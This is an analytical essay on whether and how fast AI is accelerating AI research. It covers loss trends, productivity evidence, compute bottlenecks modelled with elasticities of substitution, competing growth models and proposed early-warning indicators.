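Perplexity expresses the same result as a number of choices. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options, so lower is better.

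In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to about 14% a year.

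The ratio is so large mainly because the earlier rate was close to zero. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 had hardly any advantage over GPT-4 on this measure, despite coming almost three years later. OpenAI was improving its models in other ways, mostly through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A measure that misses most of the progress before 2026 will exaggerate any acceleration since.

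OpenAI may also have been working through a backlog of delayed improvements. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, OpenAI finished a model called Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Such a backlog would have made many improvements arrive together, even if people had made all of them without AI.

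By METR's fitted lines, loss fell by about 0.04 in the two years before February 2026 and by about 0.12 between then and November. Averaging over the whole period, as a rough way to allow for a backlog, gives a fall of about 0.06 a year, which is less than three times the earlier rate instead of seven times. If the backlog explanation is right, the fall should also slow once OpenAI has caught up.

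The measurement has problems of its own. OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, it also changed how its models divide text into pieces, and longer pieces are harder to predict. If the figures don't correct for that, they could hide some of the earlier progress. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

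Pachocki proposed using loss to set common limits on how fast companies advance. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, because loss ignores reinforcement learning. As Lorica summarises the argument, a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. They could also use the wait to find better training methods.

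Kaplan's first objection also applies to measuring research speed. OpenAI made large advances from 2023 to 2025 while its loss hardly moved, so a flat loss curve wouldn't be evidence that research had stalled. Loss does have one advantage over most tests, which stop providing useful information once models reach a perfect score.

### Who holds the data and who gains

Studies of the wider economy use the same kinds of evidence, but the figures are much smaller.

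| Kind of evidence | Wider economy | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | US workers say AI saves 1.6% of all working hours | Anthropic's research staff report four times the output |
| Experiment | Gains of 15% to 30% in field experiments | AI agents closed 97% of a gap on one problem, and two researchers closed 23% |
| Output measure | Labour productivity has grown about one point a year faster since 2023 | Anthropic's capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 |

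Test scores are in one way a better measure of output than GDP, because they record improvements in the product researchers are trying to improve. But each company's series of models is short. Economists can also compare sectors that use AI a lot with sectors that hardly use it. That comparison isn't possible among the leading AI companies, because they all use it heavily.

Unlike AI companies, statistics agencies also have little to gain from a high or low productivity figure. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic published its 80% and eightfold figures as it prepared to go public. High figures advertise Claude to customers and investors, and support Anthropic's argument that the world needs a way to slow AI down.

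A company benefits from a low estimate of AI's speedup when it has to show that its models are safe. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report put the central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public wording was defensible, but "about 2" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

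METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it used free access to Claude for the work. It disclosed that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR relies on donations.

Anthropic's private estimate, the capability index and METR's overall judgement are all near 2, but they don't independently confirm each other because all three rely on Anthropic's data. A similar investigation at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, or a trial that gave a new model first to randomly chosen research teams, would be a much better check.

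## Can economic evidence forecast the automation of AI research?

By 2025, AI had probably added no more than about half a percentage point a year to US productivity growth. This small effect is weak evidence about when AI will take over AI research, because it could do so completely with no visible change in GDP. Studies of how time savings get lost before they become output are more useful.

### A sector too small for GDP to show

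Suppose the leading AI companies employ 20,000 researchers and engineers, who cost $1 million a year each. The total is $20 billion, or about 0.06% of US GDP. By Hulten's theorem, doubling their productivity would give national TFP a one-time increase of about 0.06%. The December 2026 revision to a single quarter changed the year's productivity growth by five times as much.

The national accounts could even show a fall in research investment. Statisticians have no market price for research that a company does for its own use, so they generally value it at cost. If a company replaces $1 billion of salaries with $200 million of computing and gets the same research done, its recorded investment in research falls by $800 million.

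AI research also lacks many of the barriers that slow adoption elsewhere. Researchers do nearly all their work on computers, build the tools they use, and can use new models before customers do. By August 2025, Anthropic's staff were using Claude in more than half of their work, far more than the average US employee used AI. AI companies need little outside permission to let AI choose their next experiment, whereas a hospital must satisfy regulators and insurers before it can use AI to diagnose patients.

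Center on Long-Term Risk's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* argues more generally that economic growth lags the AI abilities that cause it. It compares forecasting AI from GDP trends to forecasting fossil fuel use from the global temperature.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model the abilities that improve AI algorithms separately from those that raise output in the wider economy. Better algorithms make AI a better researcher, which leads to still better algorithms, and this loop can speed up even if AI gets no better at running a warehouse. They think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, because a computer can quickly check whether an algorithm has improved. They call this clean separation of abilities a strong simplification.

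Small GDP gains from AI are some evidence that it can't yet automate AI research, to the extent that research and ordinary work need the same abilities. If firms got little from AI because it can't handle vague goals, it would probably struggle with parts of research too. But GDP figures don't show why the gains are small. Low use is enough to explain most of the result. That explanation doesn't apply to AI research, because AI researchers use AI heavily.

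### What does carry over from other work

In software, much of the gain from AI was lost in human review and the other steps between writing code and releasing it. In AI research, the equivalent of a release is an improvement that ends up in a finished model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers can take a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm made the model better. Using AI to propose ten times as many changes doesn't shorten that wait.

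Easy gains also run out. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest. The robot quickly picks the low apples, so extrapolating from its first day overestimates what it will add over the season.

Progress can be limited when AI improves only some parts of training. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Total computing falls from 100 to 55, so training becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. Even if AI cut that process's computing to zero, training would be only twice as efficient as before. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt, and expect AI research to have them because AI will help with some parts of training more than others.

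Relying on self-reports is another shared problem. Anthropic's researchers, like technical workers elsewhere, probably overstated how much AI helped them, so a forecast based on their figures is likely to predict automation too early.

### Ten times the researchers, the same number of chips

AI research needs computing for experiments as well as people or AI systems to plan them. A standard formula combines the two:

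research effort = (½ × labour^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ × computing^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing. Both inputs start at 1, and the halves give them equal weight. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of the product of labour and computing, which is very close to Greenblatt's rule of thumb.

Suppose automation gives a company ten times as much research labour but no more computing. With an elasticity of 0.5:

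research effort = 1 ÷ (½ ÷ 10 + ½) = 1.8

The table shows other cases, all with computing fixed.

| Research labour | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing is 0.5, even unlimited labour can at most double research effort. Ten times the labour would multiply research effort by 1.8, or by 3.3 if computing also doubled.

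Whether automated research could set off an explosion in AI's abilities without more chips therefore depends largely on the elasticity. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if the elasticity is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve, so quickly that human researchers alone could cause the explosion. They consider this fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion is possible if each improvement helps the next one more than the growing difficulty of research hinders it.

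### Two answers from the same 27 observations

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The two inputs are substitutes if companies respond by spending a larger share of their budgets on computing, and complements if that share falls.

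In the simple version, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing went with about 2.6% more computing per employee (an elasticity of substitution of 2.58), so extra researchers could make up for a shortage of chips quite easily.

The other version counts experiments instead of computing. Researchers may need to test an idea on a model nearly as large as the latest one, and those models kept growing, so the cost of a full-sized experiment rose faster than wages even as computing got cheaper. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that more researchers add nothing unless they can run more experiments.

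The simple version has better data, but controlling for the size of training runs completely changed the result, which should not have happened if the simple version were correct.

The data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they set it at one third of training computing for every company in every year, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumes that the number of full-sized experiments a company could run never changed, although that number is one of the two inputs in the second version. They acknowledge that the resulting estimate could be badly wrong. The headcounts also include sales and office staff, and some of the wages come from job adverts.

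A later Epoch AI estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, suggests that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That is nine units of experiments for each unit of training, instead of the third of a unit assumed. Using the wrong ratio would do no harm if the real ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

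Newer work has not produced a better estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote with others, calls their earlier findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that research tasks are complements, but leaves the bottleneck in computing power for experiments to future research.

The best test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper alternative of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. But in the table, doubling the researchers raises effort by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5 and 46% at 2, and few managers could tell those apart. Asking about ten times as many researchers would distinguish the two elasticities much better,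 though managers have no experience of such a change.

People who expect fast progress reply that past behaviour may be a poor guide. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a widely discussed forecast, suggests that companies with abundant AI labour could turn to research that needs fewer experiments. AI might also get better at choosing experiments, a skill researchers call taste. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests AI models on this skill against human experts, calculates that if the returns to better researchers are high enough, a fully automated laboratory could keep accelerating under almost any split of spending between experiments and AI researchers. This no longer holds if people still direct some of the experiments.

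The limit may also be tighter than the formula implies. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks. A thousand AI systems that all try the same idea achieve little more than one. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that recent algorithms bring larger gains in large training runs than in small ones, so better algorithms may have limited use without more chips.

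### Why two growth models disagree about research

In the Anthropic Institute's model of the US economy, faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. In another 2026 paper, automated research leads to explosive growth. Anton Korinek co-wrote both, so the difference comes from the assumptions rather than from opposing schools of economics.

Korinek and colleagues assume that AI does not change the share of GDP spent on research, which was 3.5% in 2024 and rises slowly. AI can therefore increase research only by making the economy larger. In the extreme scenario, GDP and the research budget are both 32% higher in 2030 than they would be without AI, but the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger. If the budget stayed 32% higher, the stock of ideas would end up about 10% larger, but this would take decades.

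Their model also doesn't let new ideas improve AI. They assume a pace of AI progress for each scenario, and that pace already includes any effect of AI on its own development. They call the small research effect "likely a lower bound".

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes the missing feedback. Progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of research elsewhere leads within six years to a singularity, where growth in the model becomes infinite. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

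The difficulty of finding new ideas also matters. Korinek and colleagues use an economy-wide estimate that 10% more research eventually raises the level of technology by about 3.5%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 10% more research on AI algorithms would raise their efficiency by about 10%, because both efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year. Feedback is much more likely to sustain itself if research yields the larger gain.

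The model in the Anthropic Institute's paper rules out an acceleration by construction, so the small effect it finds is not evidence against one. Davidson and colleagues give a better account of what full automation could do, but their simulation assumes that software research has been automated. It can't show when that will happen, or whether the remaining tasks will be as easy to automate as the earlier ones.

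### How close is the loop to sustaining itself?

Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate how strong the feedback would have to be. Suppose a model scores one point higher, and this raises research effort by 15%. Algorithms eventually become about 15% more efficient, which adds roughly another point:

6.5 × 0.15 = about 1 point

The 6.5 figure comes from the past relationship between computing and scores. If each additional point on the score increases research effort by less than 15%, each round of improvement is smaller than the last, and progress still depends on adding people or chips.

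Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. If Anthropic's staff are now four times as productive, each point raised their productivity by about 9% (1.09^16 ≈ 4), which is below the threshold. By Greenblatt's rule, a fourfold gain in researchers' output makes research only 2.1 times as fast, so each point sped up research by about 5%.

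But the threshold is just as uncertain. It is based on the assumption that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, while a newer estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list is ten times. At that rate the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the 9% figure but above the 5% one. The average could also hide a recent rise, because AI has become much more useful to researchers over the past year. The calculation is a good way to track the feedback, but it doesn't yet show whether AI research is above the threshold.

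### Revenue and exposure scores as predictors

Some forecasters extend the trend in AI revenue until it matches the size of the world economy. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* put the revenue of leading AI companies at about $20 billion and its growth at 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031.

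Revenue has since grown faster than the trend, which implied about $82 billion by the end of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic alone have reached $131 billion. If revenue grew 4.1-fold each year from there, it would reach $100 trillion in the summer of 2031. If it only doubled each year, it would take until 2036. The date therefore depends much more on the assumed growth rate than on one good year, which changes it by only a few months.

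The larger problem is that revenue measures what customers buy. A company could automate its research with a model it hasn't released, or earn hundreds of billions from customer service and routine programming while people still direct its research. The forecast gives some weight to the revenue trend but more to trends in what AI can do, partly because nobody knows what level of revenue would correspond to human-level AI.

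Revenue is a better guide to how much research companies can afford. Higher sales pay for more chips, which can speed up research even if GDP hardly changes. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their model, but note that investors, rather than customers, have paid for most AI companies' spending. Research could therefore slow if investors lost confidence, even while sales were rising.

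Exposure scores don't include dates, so they can't forecast research automation by themselves. Tom Davidson's earlier model and Epoch AI's *GATE* use a related method that divides AI research into tasks and estimates how much computing AI would need to go from doing 20% of them to doing all of them. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Davidson's model originally predicted human-level AI in 2040, but updated data on computing and algorithms bring this forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The list of tasks didn't cause this change, and such a list also does little to show how much one difficult task, such as choosing the next experiment, could hold back the rest.

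The more direct forecasts hardly use economic data. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) relies on trends in computing and algorithms. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises the estimated chance of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, after AI completed very large software projects. Those projects were easy to check, which makes them better evidence about coding than about research judgement.

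### If research were automated, when would GDP show it?

A breakthrough in automated research would raise productivity elsewhere only after companies had trained better models, released them and persuaded other firms to reorganise around them. In a review of growth theory, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production would be enough to raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up that change but might not be enough to cause it.

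A larger effect would show up sooner. Suppose productivity growth typically strays one percentage point from its trend in a given year. If better AI added one point to annual growth, it would take about four years of data to see the change clearly. An extra ten points would be obvious within a year, but that would require AI to take over much of the work outside research too.

Spending on data centres would probably rise first, since a company with a million capable AI researchers would want more chips for them. But imports would cancel much of the effect on US GDP, and construction might not keep up. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. So it is quite possible that productivity would not clearly rise until several years after AI research was automated.

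Economic growth could also take off before AI research is automated, as in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, where growth gets almost no direct help from faster research. A GDP boom would be good evidence that AI had become widely useful, but it wouldn't show that AI could improve itself without people.

### Which indicators would warn earliest

The earliest signs would appear inside AI companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking capital's share of research spending and how researchers divide their time. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to publish how they split research budgets among people, experiments and running AI systems, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

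| Indicator | What a rise would suggest | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI systems that do research, relative to salaries | AI is taking over researchers' work | AI companies |
| Share of adopted improvements that AI found without human direction | AI can do the research as well as the coding | AI companies |
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | The extra work is speeding up progress | AI companies, with rough outside estimates |
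| Long-term interest rates | Investors expect much faster growth | Anyone |
| Productivity growth outside the AI industry | Other firms are benefiting from better AI | Statistics agencies |

OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows that its researchers were relying on AI far more, but without the starting share, readers can't tell how much of the work AI had taken over.

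Interest rates are the only economic indicator in the table that could move before the technology arrives. The Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)* discusses why they might rise if investors expected AI to transform the economy. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and firms want to borrow more to invest. But inflation and government debt also move interest rates, and investors could overlook an acceleration confined to a few companies.

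The company figures would be most informative together. If spending on AI systems that do research rises while human headcount stays flat and algorithms improve faster than before, AI is probably replacing research labour successfully. If the spending rises but algorithms improve no faster, the likely explanation is that easy improvements have run out or that a shortage of chips is delaying experiments.
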